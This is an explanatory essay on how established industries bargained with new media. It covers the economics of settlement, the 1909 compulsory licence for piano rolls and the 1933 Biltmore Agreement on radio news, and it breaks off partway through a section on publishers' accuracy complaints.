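# How established industries bargained with new communication technologies, from piano rolls to AI licensing deals

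## Why established industries bargain with new media, and how to judge the results

Since about 1900, almost every new way of distributing words, music or pictures has set off a dispute between the firms that brought it to market and the industries already selling something similar. Sheet-music publishers fought the makers of piano rolls, newspapers fought radio, broadcasters fought cable television, and record companies fought online file sharing. Many disputes ended in a bargain, whether a contract, an unsigned understanding, or a law that both sides supported. Since 2023, publishers and artificial intelligence (AI) developers have been signing deals over the use of books and news articles to build chatbots and to answer their users' questions.

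Economists call the established side of such a dispute the incumbent and the newcomer the entrant. Firms move between these roles. Record companies, for example, were entrants in 1900 and incumbents in 2000.

### What each side has to trade

Most incumbents in these disputes hold copyrights. Copyright gives the owner control over copying, distributing and publicly performing a work for a limited number of years. It covers expression but not facts or ideas, so copyright alone does not stop a radio station from reporting, in its own words, an event that a newspaper uncovered. The American fair use rule also permits some copying without consent or payment. To decide whether a use is fair, judges weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. They have no formula for combining these four factors,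 so the result of a fair use case is hard to predict.

A licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. One owner and one user can negotiate a bilateral licence, and they may make it exclusive, which bars the owner from giving anyone else the same permission. When a user needs works from thousands of owners, the owners can appoint a body to sell one collective licence and share out the money. Under a compulsory, or statutory, licence, anyone who pays a fixed or regulated fee can use the work, and the owner cannot refuse. Congress created the first American compulsory licence in 1909, for mechanical copies of songs.

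Besides permission, an incumbent can withhold the content itself, which matters even where no copyright applies. A radio station in the 1930s that wanted a steady supply of news needed someone to provide it. An incumbent can also withhold political consent, meaning its agreement not to fight the entrant before legislators and regulators. Tim Wu's *Copyright's Communications Policy* (2004) gives an example. American broadcasters had persuaded the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, to keep cable television largely out of the big cities. In 1971 they agreed to let those limits be loosened, and in return the cable companies agreed to accept some form of copyright payment.

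Entrants mostly offer money. They can also offer to limit their service, for example by delaying it or leaving parts of it out, or to drop a legal challenge. Dropping a challenge can be very valuable to an incumbent, because a ruling for one entrant often allows all the others to enter too.

### A worked example

Suppose a copyright owner sues an entrant for $200 million. Both sides think the owner has a 30% chance of winning, and each would spend $10 million on a trial. The entrant expects to lose 30% of $200 million, or $60 million, plus its legal costs, so it will pay up to $70 million to avoid the trial. The owner expects to win $60 million minus its legal costs, so it will accept anything above $50 million. Any settlement between $50 million and $70 million leaves both better off than going to court. That $20 million range equals the combined legal costs they save by settling.

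The Harvard economist Steven Shavell sets out this standard model of settlement in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003), along with its main complication, that the parties may disagree about the odds. If the owner believes it has a 45% chance of winning, it expects $90 million less costs and will not accept less than $80 million. The entrant still refuses to pay more than $70 million, so they cannot settle. A settlement is possible only if the owner's estimate of the expected judgment exceeds the entrant's by no more than their combined legal costs. Here that allows a gap of ten percentage points between their estimates of the odds. If the claim were $2 billion and the costs stayed the same, the largest gap would be one point.

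Confidence alone doesn't cause trials. Two parties who both put the owner's chance of winning at 90% will settle, at a higher price than if they both thought the chance was lower. Shavell also notes that legal costs tend to rise with the size of the claim, which widens the settlement range again. Talks can fail even when that range exists, because neither side knows the other's limit. In one of Shavell's examples, a plaintiff who faces three types of defendant and cannot tell them apart does best by making a demand that 30% of defendants will refuse.

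Wu uses the same logic to explain why disputes over new media drag on for years. They would settle quickly, he argues, if everyone knew how likely the government was to take each side. But major new distribution technologies arrive about once a decade at best, so there are few precedents. Courts, Congress, regulators and competition authorities may disagree, and even a favourable ruling may be impossible to enforce. Both sides therefore spend heavily on persuasion. Wu does not call all of this spending waste, because a government that announced the winner on the first day would end the conflict but might pick the worse technology.

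### Who pays for the deal

The outcome changes if a second entrant wants the same content and would pay the owner $15 million for it. The first entrant expects to earn an extra $40 million if this competitor never launches, largely by charging its own customers more. It therefore offers the owner $25 million on top of the settlement to make the licence exclusive. The owner is $10 million better off than if it had licensed both firms, and the first entrant is $15 million better off. The second entrant has no business and the public pays higher prices, though neither took part in the negotiation.

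Exclusive terms are not always harmful, since a firm that knows nobody else will have the content may invest more in presenting and promoting it. But the fact that both signatories agreed doesn't show whether the terms are harmful, because the harm would fall on other people.

The US Supreme Court considered a real arrangement of this kind, in the drug industry, in *FTC v. Actavis, Inc* (2013). Solvay held a patent on the testosterone drug AndroGel. When Actavis applied to sell a cheaper generic and argued that the patent was invalid, Solvay sued, and they settled in 2006. Unusually, Solvay paid the company it had sued. Actavis was to receive an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and it agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. The companies described the payments as fees for services, such as promoting AndroGel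 to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, alleged that the services had little value and that Solvay was paying its competitor to stay out of the market.

The Court held that such a deal can break competition law even if a valid patent would have allowed the same exclusion, because the patent's validity was in dispute. It declined to presume these deals unlawful and told lower courts to weigh each one. It also left the companies an easy alternative, to agree on an early entry date with no payment to stay out. Copyright is a close parallel because it is also an exclusive right of uncertain strength, and a settlement can also end the one challenge that might have opened the market to everybody. But a drug patent can block every copy of that drug, whereas an entrant refused one publisher's books can often license another's.

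Settlement can also harm outsiders, because a trial may set a precedent and reveal facts, both of which can benefit the public. Shavell observes that the parties may have reasons to avoid this. A firm with a defective product, for instance, may pay extra to settle so that the defect stays secret. He doubts that the loss of precedents matters much for law in general, since courts hear far more cases than they need to develop the rules. That argument is weaker for new media. If a new medium comes along once a decade, one private settlement can leave its central legal question unanswered for years, and every later entrant has to guess at the answer. The prospect of settlement also affects behaviour before any dispute begins. *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (Shavell, 2026) finds that this prospect discourages infringement by making suing more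 attractive, but also encourages it by making it cheaper to be sued.

### Three accounts of what incumbents want

Wu argues that the usual justification for copyright, that authors need a reward, explains only part of the law. Much of the American copyright statute consists of compulsory licences and immunities written for particular kinds of business, such as cable operators, satellite services, webcasters and jukebox owners. These provisions set the terms of competition between rival distributors and have little to do with anyone's incentive to write a song. An incumbent can try to use copyright to deny an entrant the works it needs, or it can let the entrant in and take a share of the proceeds.

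Wu thinks the danger depends on who owns the works. A broadcaster that controls programmes has a reason to withhold them from a competing distributor. Songwriters who own no distribution business have a reason to band together and charge a high price, but they still want their songs played. Wu therefore considers the broadcaster the more serious threat to innovation. In his reading, American courts and Congress from 1900 to 1976 generally refused to let incumbents shut out entrants, and made the entrants pay instead. He concedes that there are too few examples for a firm conclusion, and that judges hardly ever gave preventing such exclusion as their reason.

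Randal Picker's *Copyright as Entry Policy* (2002) starts from a similar point, that a new distributor needs something to distribute ("Empty pipes accomplish little") and copyright law largely decides whether it can get it. But Picker is more worried than Wu about the compulsory licence as a remedy. His main example is internet radio. American over-the-air stations have long played records without paying for the use of the recording, though they do pay for the song. A 1995 statute gave record companies a new right over digital transmissions, and a 1998 amendment put webcasters under a compulsory licence, with a fee. Record companies gained an income, and the old stations gained protection from competitors who had to pay for something they got free. The licence therefore worked as a barrier to entry even though no webcaster was refused one.

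The effect of a compulsory licence depends mostly on its rate and on who is exempt from it. Picker does not conclude that entrants should get content for free. A new service may destroy the market that was paying for existing works, so we cannot assume those works would have been created anyway.

Both of these accounts concern money and market position. In *Media at War* (1995), the media historian Gwenyth Jackaway argues that a new medium also threatens an established industry's identity, structure and function. Radio threatened newspapers' identity when announcers began reading the news, because newspapermen then had to ask what a journalist was. It upset the industry's structure, or division of labour, by letting the news agencies reach the public without going through a newspaper. It also threatened the industry's function in public life, because live election reports endangered newspapers'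 place as the main source of political information.

Jackaway also describes "sacred rhetoric," in which an incumbent defends itself by appealing to an ideal the whole society values. Newspapers in the 1930s warned that radio news endangered objectivity, property rights and democracy. They could thus present a commercial grievance as a public concern and make a respectable case for legal restrictions. Jackaway thinks it is impossible to know whether they believed their own warnings.

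She built her model on one conflict, which led to the Biltmore Agreement of 1933 restricting radio news, and she accepts that the economic threat to newspapers was real. But her model also explains choices that the settlement arithmetic doesn't. An owner who cares only about money would take the $60 million in the example above, while one who thinks the entrant is usurping the owner's place in society may turn down $70 million, or ask for limits on the new service that bring in no revenue.

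### Safety, access and concentration

A bargain that suits its signatories may be good or bad for everyone else, and three tests help to tell which. One is whether the bargain changed the new medium's safety, meaning here how accurate, reliable or hazardous it was for the public. The parties were seldom negotiating about safety, and incumbents have an obvious motive for raising it, so a newspaper publisher's warning about inaccurate radio news is much weaker evidence than a record of actual errors.

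Access covers who could use the new medium or its content, how soon, and at what price. One of these can improve while another gets worse. A compulsory licence, for example, may bring a service to millions of people sooner but make it more expensive than it would have been with no licence fee.

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20:

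30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

The index nears zero when many small firms share the market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. American competition authorities call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above that. If an exclusive licence drives out one of the two smaller firms and its customers divide evenly among the other three, the index rises to 3,400. For comparison, the authorities presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is likely to increase market power if it adds more than 100 points.

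The HHI counts only firms already in the market, so a bargain that stops a competitor from ever launching leaves the index unchanged. The index also depends on how the market is defined. The same licence can concentrate the market for a new service while leaving the market for the underlying books or songs as fragmented as before.

### Why cause is hard to prove

To judge what a bargain did, one needs to know what would have happened without it, and there is usually no comparison case. The American cable industry received a copyright licence and was freed from most federal limits within a few years, but there was no second American cable industry without those changes to compare it with. In the Actavis case, the lower court feared that the parties would face long and costly litigation just to show how competition would have gone had they never settled. The Supreme Court responded partly by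 treating a large unexplained payment as evidence that the patent holder doubted its patent. Historians can sometimes reason in the same way from the terms of a deal, but those terms are evidence of what the parties expected, which may differ from what the deal caused.

The cases that people remember are also unrepresentative. Shavell reports that over 96% of civil cases in American state courts end without a trial, as did almost 98% of those in the federal courts in 2001. Some of these were dismissals, and many more disputes settle before anyone files a suit. The few cases that reach trial tend to be those in which the two sides disagreed most about who would win. Famous judgments therefore come disproportionately from times when the law was unusually unclear, and they are a poor guide to the ordinary licence signed in private. Entrants that gave up before launching because they could not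 get content on any terms leave almost no record. A history based on well-documented cases will probably understate the harm that bargains did to access.

Comparing countries helps somewhat in judging a bargain's effects, since the same technology often arrived in several places under different rules. But countries that chose different rules usually already differed in the strength of their publishers or the size of their public broadcasters, and those differences may explain both the rules and the results. It also helps somewhat to check whether a change began before the bargain that supposedly produced it.

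## Player pianos and the first compulsory licence, 1882 to 1909

A player piano plays music from a long roll of paper punched with holes. The paper passes over a row of air ducts and seals each one until a hole reaches it. Air then enters the duct and triggers the mechanism that strikes the note. A hole's position across the paper determines which note sounds, and its length determines how long the note lasts.

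Manufacturers could make a roll by recording a pianist on a special piano, copying another company's roll, or having an arranger work from printed sheet music and mark on paper where each hole should go. In 1902 they made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls in the United States, where people were using 70,000 to 75,000 instruments that played them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). That case decided whether a roll was a copy of the sheet music.

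In testimony printed in the House Committee on Patents' *Arguments before the Committee on Patents of the House of Representatives* (1906), the bandleader John Philip Sousa told Congress that manufacturers took one copy of a piece, turned out a thousand or more rolls or records, and paid the owner nothing. He also warned that "these infernal machines" would stop people singing and ruin American music. Gwenyth Jackaway found a similar appeal to shared ideals in newspapers' attacks on radio. When Senator Reed Smoot asked whether a royalty would reduce the use of the machines, Sousa admitted that it probably wouldn't, but thought it would "reduce two wrongs to one."

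The courts had so far sided with the manufacturers. In 1882 the Automatic Music Paper Company paid the songwriter Harry Kennedy for permission to put "Cradle's Empty, Baby's Gone" on a roll, although no clear precedent required it to, according to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018). Kennedy and the company then sued a competitor that had used the song without paying. In 1888 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled against them because the perforated paper was, in his view, part of a machine and did not serve the purpose of sheet music. English judges ruled the same way on piano rolls in 1900, and a court in Washington did so on phonograph cylinders in 1901. By then the paper company had merged into what became the Aeolian Company, the largest American maker of player pianos.

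### Aeolian's contracts

In 1902, although no court had ruled for the publishers, Aeolian began buying roll-making rights from them. On 30 April it signed two agreements with the Clayton F. Summy Company, a Chicago music publisher. The first gave Aeolian the exclusive right to make rolls of every composition Summy owned or might later acquire. The agreement excluded phonographs, music boxes and hand organs. Aeolian would pay 10% of the sheet music's list price for each roll sold, up to 50 cents, and would sue infringers at its own expense. The agreement would cover new copyrights for 35 years from the first payment, and each licence would last as long as the copyright.

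Under the second agreement, Aeolian would fund a test case against another manufacturer and would owe Summy nothing unless the final court ruled that copyright covered rolls. Even then, it would owe nothing for rolls it had already made. The terms other than the test case took effect only once Aeolian told Summy that enough other publishers had signed. More than 80 leading publishers eventually signed contracts with Aeolian.

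Aeolian financed a lawsuit that could have forced it to pay for music it was getting free, but a win would also have left its competitors with no legal way to make rolls of the same songs. Aeolian was an entrant relative to the publishers but an incumbent relative to smaller roll makers. Its exclusive licences would have given control of the songs to a distributor with competitors to shut out, which is the situation that worries Wu most.

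### What counts as a copy

White-Smith, a Boston publisher, sued the Apollo Company over rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe." People in the trade generally understood that Aeolian was behind the suit. Apollo won in the trial court in 1905, on appeal in 1906, and in the Supreme Court on 24 February 1908.

White-Smith argued that copyright protected the order of the notes in any recorded form. Apollo replied that it protected only the tangible sheet of music against duplication. Justice William Day, writing for the Court, agreed with Apollo. He defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation," and according to most of the testimony, even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as music. He added that under a broader definition music boxes would infringe too, and that Congress had repeatedly amended the copyright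 law without overturning the earlier rulings. Day thought that if manufacturers were using music without paying for it, Congress should address the problem.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes concurred because of those earlier rulings, but he disliked the result. He wrote that a piece of music is an arrangement of sounds and that, on principle, anything that mechanically reproduces the arrangement should count as a copy. If the statute was too narrow for that, he thought Congress should widen it unless some other policy consideration stood in the way, and Congress had been hearing about one for two years.

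### The charge of monopoly

A bill introduced in 1906 would have given copyright owners full control over any device that reproduced their music. The Librarian of Congress, Herbert Putnam, had organised the conferences that led to it. He admitted to the committee that his office had neither invited the roll makers who now opposed the bill nor told them what was in it.

John J. O'Connell, who later helped to defend Apollo in the Supreme Court, spoke for ten independent player-piano makers in New York. He said Aeolian had first tried to monopolise the business through patents, but had failed because perforated music was as old as the hand organ. He said it had then turned to copyright, and planned to ask Congress for whatever the courts refused. To support this, he put the Summy contracts into the record. G. Howlett Davis, an inventor who had worked for Aeolian and then fought it in court for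 years, called the arrangement a "monopolistic octopus," with Aeolian as its head and brains and the publishers as its arms.

Both men had an interest in the outcome, and Davis also had a grudge, but the contracts did exist. The composer Victor Herbert denied that Aeolian or any publisher controlled his future music, and Sousa said that no instrument company had ever approached him. O'Connell granted that Herbert and Sousa were too big to control but claimed that nearly every other composer was not.

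Aeolian did not testify. At its request the lawyer Nathan Burkan, who also represented the music publishers' association, wrote a pamphlet denying the charge. He acknowledged the 1902 contracts and Aeolian's promise to fund the litigation, which had already cost it $50,000. But he argued that the contracts left out plenty of popular music and did not cover sound recordings. Mostly IP History finds this only half reassuring, since it suggests the bill would still have given Aeolian a dominant position in player pianos.

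Frank Currier, who chaired the House committee, asked the two opponents, Davis and O'Connell, whether they would object to paying a reasonable royalty if every company could use the music on the same terms. Both said, with some conditions, that they would not.

### How the two-cent licence worked

Congress took almost three more years to turn Currier's question into law. The trade paper *The Talking Machine World* (1906) reported that roll makers and phonograph companies formed the American Musical Copyright League in October 1906 to seek a complete exemption. According to Harry Henn's study of the later bills, reprinted in the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960), Smoot urged the rival groups to work out a bill together after the White-Smith decision. Songwriters, piano makers and phonograph companies agreed on a licence open to anyone who paid a royalty. The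 songwriters and piano makers accepted two cents a copy, but the phonograph companies thought that was too much for cheap records.

Some music publishers still objected. Members of Congress tried several other formulas, including 10% of a roll's retail price and 5% of the manufacturer's receipts, before returning to a flat two cents, which was then about 5% of the manufacturer's price. The president signed the act on 4 March 1909.

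Under the new law, the owner of a song published and copyrighted after 1 July 1909 had the exclusive right to make rolls and records of it. Older songs remained free for manufacturers to use. But once the owner of a newer song made a roll or record, permitted one, or knowingly let one appear, any other company could make its own for two cents a copy. That company had to notify the owner by registered mail and pay each month for the copies it had manufactured. The owner had to file a notice of the first use with the Copyright Office, or a later infringer would have a complete defence.

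Suppose a publisher licensed Aeolian to make rolls of a new song at five cents each and promised to license nobody else. A competitor could send its notice, make 10,000 rolls and owe the publisher $200, and neither Aeolian nor the publisher could stop it. Aeolian would soon want to pay two cents as well. Congress later created a compulsory licence for cable television, and there are now proposals to create one for AI.

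### Who gained, and whether there was a monopoly to prevent

Songwriters and publishers gained income that the Supreme Court had just denied them. In 1909 composers believed that the most popular songs sold 100,000 records, which would bring in $2,000 at two cents a record. But the money went to the copyright owner, so a songwriter who had sold the copyright to a publisher got only what their contract provided.

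Phonograph companies did less well. The Victor Talking Machine Company had told Congress that it would accept royalties but wanted copyright in its own recordings, because a competitor could duplicate a finished disc without paying the performer. Congress did not grant this protection, and recordings had no federal copyright until 1972.

The 1909 law is usually credited with stopping Aeolian from monopolising piano rolls. The House committee did include the compulsory licence to prevent a monopoly, and its report described both the 1902 contracts and a later set that depended on Congress creating a new right over rolls. Whether the licence had that effect is harder to establish, partly because Aeolian could have gained a monopoly only if Congress had created the right without a compulsory licence. After the White-Smith decision, anybody could make a roll of any song for nothing, so Aeolian's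 exclusive contracts gave it no power over its competitors. The licence therefore let Congress give songwriters a royalty without shutting out the smaller roll makers. Compared with having no new law, it made rolls of new songs slightly more expensive to produce.

It is also doubtful how complete the monopoly would have been. Witnesses disagreed about whether the 1902 contracts would still apply if Aeolian lost its test case and Congress then created the right. Walter Bacon, the treasurer of White-Smith, complained afterwards that opponents had greatly exaggerated the danger, though he was hardly neutral. The strongest reason for doubt is that the contracts did not cover phonographs. By 1909 Americans had bought well over a million phonographs and tens of millions of records, so a company that controlled every piano roll would still have faced competition from recorded music. But a full monopoly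 of rolls could have ruined the independent player-piano makers, whose instruments were useless without rolls.

The licence made songs available to every manufacturer, but manufacturers still needed shops to sell their rolls, and it did not prevent restrictive practices unrelated to song copyrights. The Federal Trade Commission (1920) ordered Aeolian to stop fixing the prices at which dealers resold its player pianos, phonographs and records. It also banned contracts that made dealers promote Aeolian's phonographs and records as their "best and unqualified leader" over competing goods. The commission dismissed a further charge that Aeolian sold its pipe-organ rolls only to people who had bought its organs. Q.R.S., which had made the rolls at issue in the White-Smith case, later went to court over an order against contracts that barred its customers from selling competitors' goods, in *Q.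 R. S. Music Co. v. Federal Trade Commission*.

### Whether two cents was too little

Congress was worried in 1909 because Aeolian's deals with more than 80 publishers were exclusive. Many scholars explain compulsory licences as a way to avoid the cost of negotiating with many owners, but that explanation doesn't fit this case well, because Aeolian had managed to sign up so many publishers.

Jacob Noti-Victor, a law professor, offers a different explanation in *Reconceptualizing Compulsory Copyright Licenses* (2020). He argues that the music licences were meant to hold down what copyright owners could charge, so that new technologies such as the player piano and the record player could spread. On this view, the licence resembles fair use applied to a whole industry, but with payment.

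The 1909 record only partly supports this argument. Some members of Congress did oppose any new burden on the music-loving public, and two cents was less than Aeolian had agreed to pay on any piece of sheet music listed above 20 cents. But Aeolian's price also bought exclusivity, so it doesn't show what an ordinary licence would have cost. The songwriters' representatives had also accepted two cents as reasonable, which makes it look more like a negotiated price than a discount Congress imposed on them. The argument is stronger for later decades, when rate-setters had explicit policy criteria to apply. In 2018 Congress replaced those criteria with a test of what a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree to.

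In 1909 Congress fixed the price in cents, not as a percentage, and it was still two cents when Henn wrote in 1956, despite decades of inflation. Owners could not hold out for more because any company could use the statutory rate, so the parties could only bargain downwards from it. Songwriters and publishers still complain that regulated rates underpay them, and many have called for Congress to stop regulating music prices.

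A low rate doesn't guarantee cheap music either. In *The Seesaw Effect*, Lichtman compares music rights to a pair of shoes. If the government forces down the price of right shoes, the price of left shoes rises. He is writing about streaming, where a service needs rights to both the song and the recording. In 1909 the recording had no copyright, but a star singer could still bargain for a high fee. Sousa told Congress that the phonograph companies paid Enrico Caruso $3,000 to make a record. Some of what the companies saved on songs may have gone to singers like Caruso, and some to company profits, rather than to lower record prices.

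## Newspapers against radio news, 1922 to 1939

Congress could decide who controlled the songs that roll makers needed, but copyright gave newspapers little power over the news that radio stations needed because it does not protect facts. In the 1920s, however, few American stations employed reporters. An announcer who wanted fresh news had to read from a newspaper or get bulletins from a news agency, which gathers stories and sends them by telegraph to many papers. Newspapers hoped to keep radio out of the news business by cutting off that supply.

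The largest of the three main news agencies, the Associated Press (AP), was a cooperative whose members contributed their local stories and could use everybody else's. The other two, the United Press (UP) and the International News Service (INS), employed their own reporters and sold their stories to client papers. In 1922 AP told its members not to broadcast its news, including stories written by a member's own staff, which AP also considered its property.

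Not all newspapers wanted this ban, as Jackaway shows. By the end of 1922 the Department of Commerce counted 69 papers that owned stations, mostly to promote themselves. The Chicago Tribune, for example, called its station WGN, for "World's Greatest Newspaper." UP and INS gave such stations free bulletins in return for on-air credit, hoping to win the papers as customers. A small paper without a station had more reason to want the ban, because a bigger member's broadcast could bring the day's main story into local homes before the small paper had set it in type.

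In November 1924 the Tribune and 28 other papers, many of them AP members, broadcast UP's presidential election returns. The following April AP gave way and let its members broadcast news of "transcendent" importance. In 1928 all three agencies gave their election returns to radio.

### Was radio taking the newspapers' money?

The Depression made publishers much more hostile. Their advertising income fell by almost half in four years while radio's grew. Jackaway reproduces these estimates from the trade press:

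| Year | Newspaper advertising ($ million) | Radio advertising ($ million) | Daily newspaper circulation (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 800 | 40 | 39.4 |
| 1931 | 620 | 80 | 38.8 |
| 1933 | 450 | 65 | 35.2 |
| 1935 | 530 | 105 | 38.2 |
| 1937 | 600 | 145 | 41.4 |

Between 1929 and 1933, newspapers' annual advertising income fell by $350 million and radio's rose by $25 million. Even if every extra radio dollar had come from a newspaper, radio would explain only about 7% of the loss. The 1937 figures give more support to the publishers' complaint that radio was taking their advertising. Newspaper circulation had passed its 1929 level by then, but newspaper advertising income was still $200 million below its 1929 level, while radio's was $105 million above. The Depression therefore caused most of the early loss, but radio probably took some advertising permanently.

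Publishers also had reason to worry about their biggest accounts, the national advertisers. In 1933 these advertisers spent $145 million in newspapers and $49.5 million on radio, according to Time's *Press* (1934), so radio already received about a quarter of the combined total.

### The cut-off of April 1933

Before the presidential election of November 1932, UP offered its returns to the two national networks, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) and the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), for $1,000. NBC refused to pay. CBS accepted, but UP then consulted its client papers and raised the price to half the cost of its election coverage, probably $35,000 to $60,000. CBS refused, and INS would neither sell nor give its returns to radio. Days before the vote, AP offered its own returns free. UP didn't want its rival to get all the credit, and on election night the UP printers at the networks'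 headquarters "mysteriously" came on. CBS also got INS reports through a New York newspaper. The networks broadcast news from all three agencies and paid none of them.

AP received many angry letters and polled its members. More than 90% replied, and over 70% opposed giving the radio networks bulletins even for events of transcendent importance. Most of the opponents were small papers without radio stations, but every paper's vote counted equally.

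Two months before the AP's annual meeting, a gunman shot at President-elect Franklin Roosevelt in Miami while the reporters travelling with him waited at the railway station. A CBS official on holiday nearby heard a local station's live broadcast, and within minutes CBS broadcast the news nationally.

In April 1933 AP's members voted to stop supplying news to the networks. Members with stations could broadcast only occasional bulletins of 30 words, without sponsors, and had to pay AP an extra charge. UP and INS soon followed under pressure from their own clients. The American Newspaper Publishers Association (ANPA) recommended that papers print radio programme listings only as paid advertising, though it could not force them to.

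Some stations gave up on newscasts. The Indianapolis Star dropped its evening ones because the permitted bulletins were too short to be useful. CBS instead created the Columbia News Service under Paul White, a former UP editor, with bureaus in New York, Washington, Chicago, Los Angeles and London. NBC relied largely on one man, Abe Schechter, who gathered news by telephone and found that officials who kept newspaper reporters waiting outside would take a call from NBC. The boycott pushed the networks into the reporting that newspapers most wanted to keep for themselves.

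### Why the networks gave in

Many papers responded by dropping CBS's programme listings while still printing those of other stations. Earlier boycotts of listings had usually failed. In 1926 the New York Telegram resumed printing them after thousands of readers complained, and its competitors followed within a week. A boycott of one network was easier to sustain because readers could still look up NBC's programmes. It was also more dangerous to CBS, because sponsors preferred programmes listed in the papers and could move to NBC. NBC had almost no news operation to lose and was ready to settle.

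The Nation's *Radio Invades Journalism* (1935) reports that publishers also threatened political trouble, raising the possibility of a congressional investigation into how the government allocated wavelengths. Stations had to renew their licences every six months, and Congress was about to take up what became the Communications Act of 1934. Educators, religious leaders and labour organisers were already campaigning against commercial radio. Harold Davis, publisher of a small Californian daily, had written to some 900 papers urging them to help drive direct advertising off the air.

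Jackaway thinks this threat explains much of the networks' surrender, and the magazine Broadcasting said at the time that they hoped to forestall "newspaper agitation" in the next session of Congress. But she accepts the historian Robert McChesney's finding that most newspapers did little for the reform campaign. After the deal they did nothing for it. Congress passed the 1934 act without any major reallocation of frequencies and rejected a proposal to reserve a quarter of them for non-commercial use. The proposal might well have failed even without the deal, so it is hard to say how much the networks gained from their concessions.

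### The Biltmore Agreement

In early December 1933 CBS's president, William Paley, asked the publishers for a meeting. On 11 and 12 December the heads of both networks met representatives of the three agencies, the ANPA and the National Association of Broadcasters at the Hotel Biltmore in New York. The terms were these:

- CBS would close its news service, and NBC would not build one.
- The agencies would send news to a new Press-Radio Bureau, which would write two bulletins a day of at most five minutes each. The broadcasters would pay for it.
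- Stations could not broadcast the morning bulletin before 9:30 a.m. or the evening one before 9 p.m., by which time the newspapers would be on sale.
- No advertiser could sponsor the bulletins.
- Radio commentators could not discuss news less than 12 hours old, and had to keep to background and general analysis.
- Stations owned by newspapers would keep to a comparable schedule.
- The bureau could issue special bulletins on events of transcendent importance, but these had to send listeners to the newspapers for the details.

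A joint committee would run the plan, but the ANPA's radio committee had to approve its decisions. Time called the settlement an armistice. The networks had given up their reporters, their news advertising and control over when they aired news, in return for bulletins they had to pay for.

The parties left the agreement unsigned because the ANPA's lawyer, Elisha Hanson, warned that opponents might attack a signed document as an illegal pact between competitors to restrain trade. They relied on one another's good faith instead. American competition law also covers unwritten understandings, so leaving the deal unsigned made it harder to prove but did not make it lawful. The lack of a signature also left the publishers with no contract to enforce.

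The newspapers' legal position was weaker than Solvay's in the Actavis case, because Solvay held a patent. In 1918 the Supreme Court had stopped INS from taking AP's stories, but it treated the copying as unfair competition between rival agencies. AP and several newspapers then sued stations that read out their news. In the most important case, against station KVOS in Washington state, a trial judge ruled that a station which charged its listeners nothing was not competing with newspapers to sell news. An appeal court reversed the ruling because the station and the newspapers both sold advertising. In 1936 the Supreme Court sent the case back on technical grounds without settling the question.

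A complete victory in these cases would only have stopped stations from copying news. To keep stations from hiring their own reporters, as CBS had done, the publishers needed an agreement.

### Transradio and the collapse

The networks owned or were affiliated with only about 150 of the country's 600 stations. The president of the National Association of Broadcasters, who spoke for the independents at the Biltmore, said he could not commit them to the plan, and they never accepted it. The independents still wanted news that they could run with advertising, and nobody who had agreed to the plan would sell it to them.

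Herbert Moore had been CBS's news editor until the network closed its news service. He hired many of his former colleagues and founded the Transradio Press Service, which began work in March 1934, the same month as the Press-Radio Bureau. The publishers' agreement had given him trained staff and customers. Within nine months he claimed more than 150 client stations and part-time correspondents in over 700 towns.

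The Nation describes Transradio's fairly strict rules on advertising. A five-minute bulletin could carry one commercial of 100 words, kept clearly separate from the news. An advertiser that tried to remove a story it disliked could lose its contract. These rules let Transradio sell sponsored news while limiting the sponsor's influence over it, which the Biltmore parties had not tried to do.

The bureau tried to compete by relaxing its rules on the length and timing of bulletins and opening an office in Los Angeles. It also interpreted "transcendent" so loosely that it issued 4,670 special bulletins in its first year, about 13 a day.

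Many publishers had meanwhile stopped observing their own restriction. By the spring of 1935, 27 publishers who owned stations were buying Transradio's service for them, yet at the ANPA's meeting that April the same publishers voted to continue the Press-Radio Bureau for another year. Each of them gained if other stations kept to the plan, and gained more by quietly ignoring it. UP and INS were in a similar position, since they were losing a growing market to Transradio for the benefit of newspapers, some of which broke the rules themselves.

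Soon after the meeting, UP and INS began selling news for sponsored broadcasts, first to newspaper-owned stations and then to any station. By the end of June, CBS had arranged for five of its own stations to buy UP's news for sponsored programmes. The restrictions had held for about 14 months.

In May 1935 Transradio had also brought the suit that Hanson feared, demanding $1,170,000 from the networks, the agencies, the ANPA and about 1,400 publishers. The publishers replied that unsponsored bulletins were not commerce, and that they could not have conspired against a company that did not yet exist. Jackaway could not establish how the case ended, but Moore seems never to have collected damages. The unsigned deal collapsed under market pressure without a clear court ruling.

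The Press-Radio Bureau continued with news from AP alone until December 1938. In the spring of 1939, AP finally allowed sponsored broadcasts of its news.

Publishers who could not restrict radio could still buy stations. Between 1934 and 1938 the number of stations that newspapers owned or were affiliated with rose from 100 to 211, or from about 15% of all stations to nearly 30%. The agreement may not have caused this, because papers had been buying stations since the early 1920s and radio was profitable. But these ties between newspapers and stations outlasted the Press-Radio Bureau, and in more towns one owner controlled both the local paper and a station that might have competed with it. The HHI would not capture this if it were calculated separately for newspapers and radio. The agreement had also unintentionally added a fourth national news agency, so it is hard to say whether it made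 the supply of news more or less concentrated.

### Were publishers right about accuracy?

Publishers complained that radio was taking their advertising and readers. They also attacked radio news as inaccurate and hysterical, and said that untrained people produced it. Roy Howard, head of the Scripps-Howard newspaper chain, asked whether "grocery clerks and filling station attendants" were competent to gather news. In 1931 an association of Minnesota editors called for a law against loose rumours on the air.

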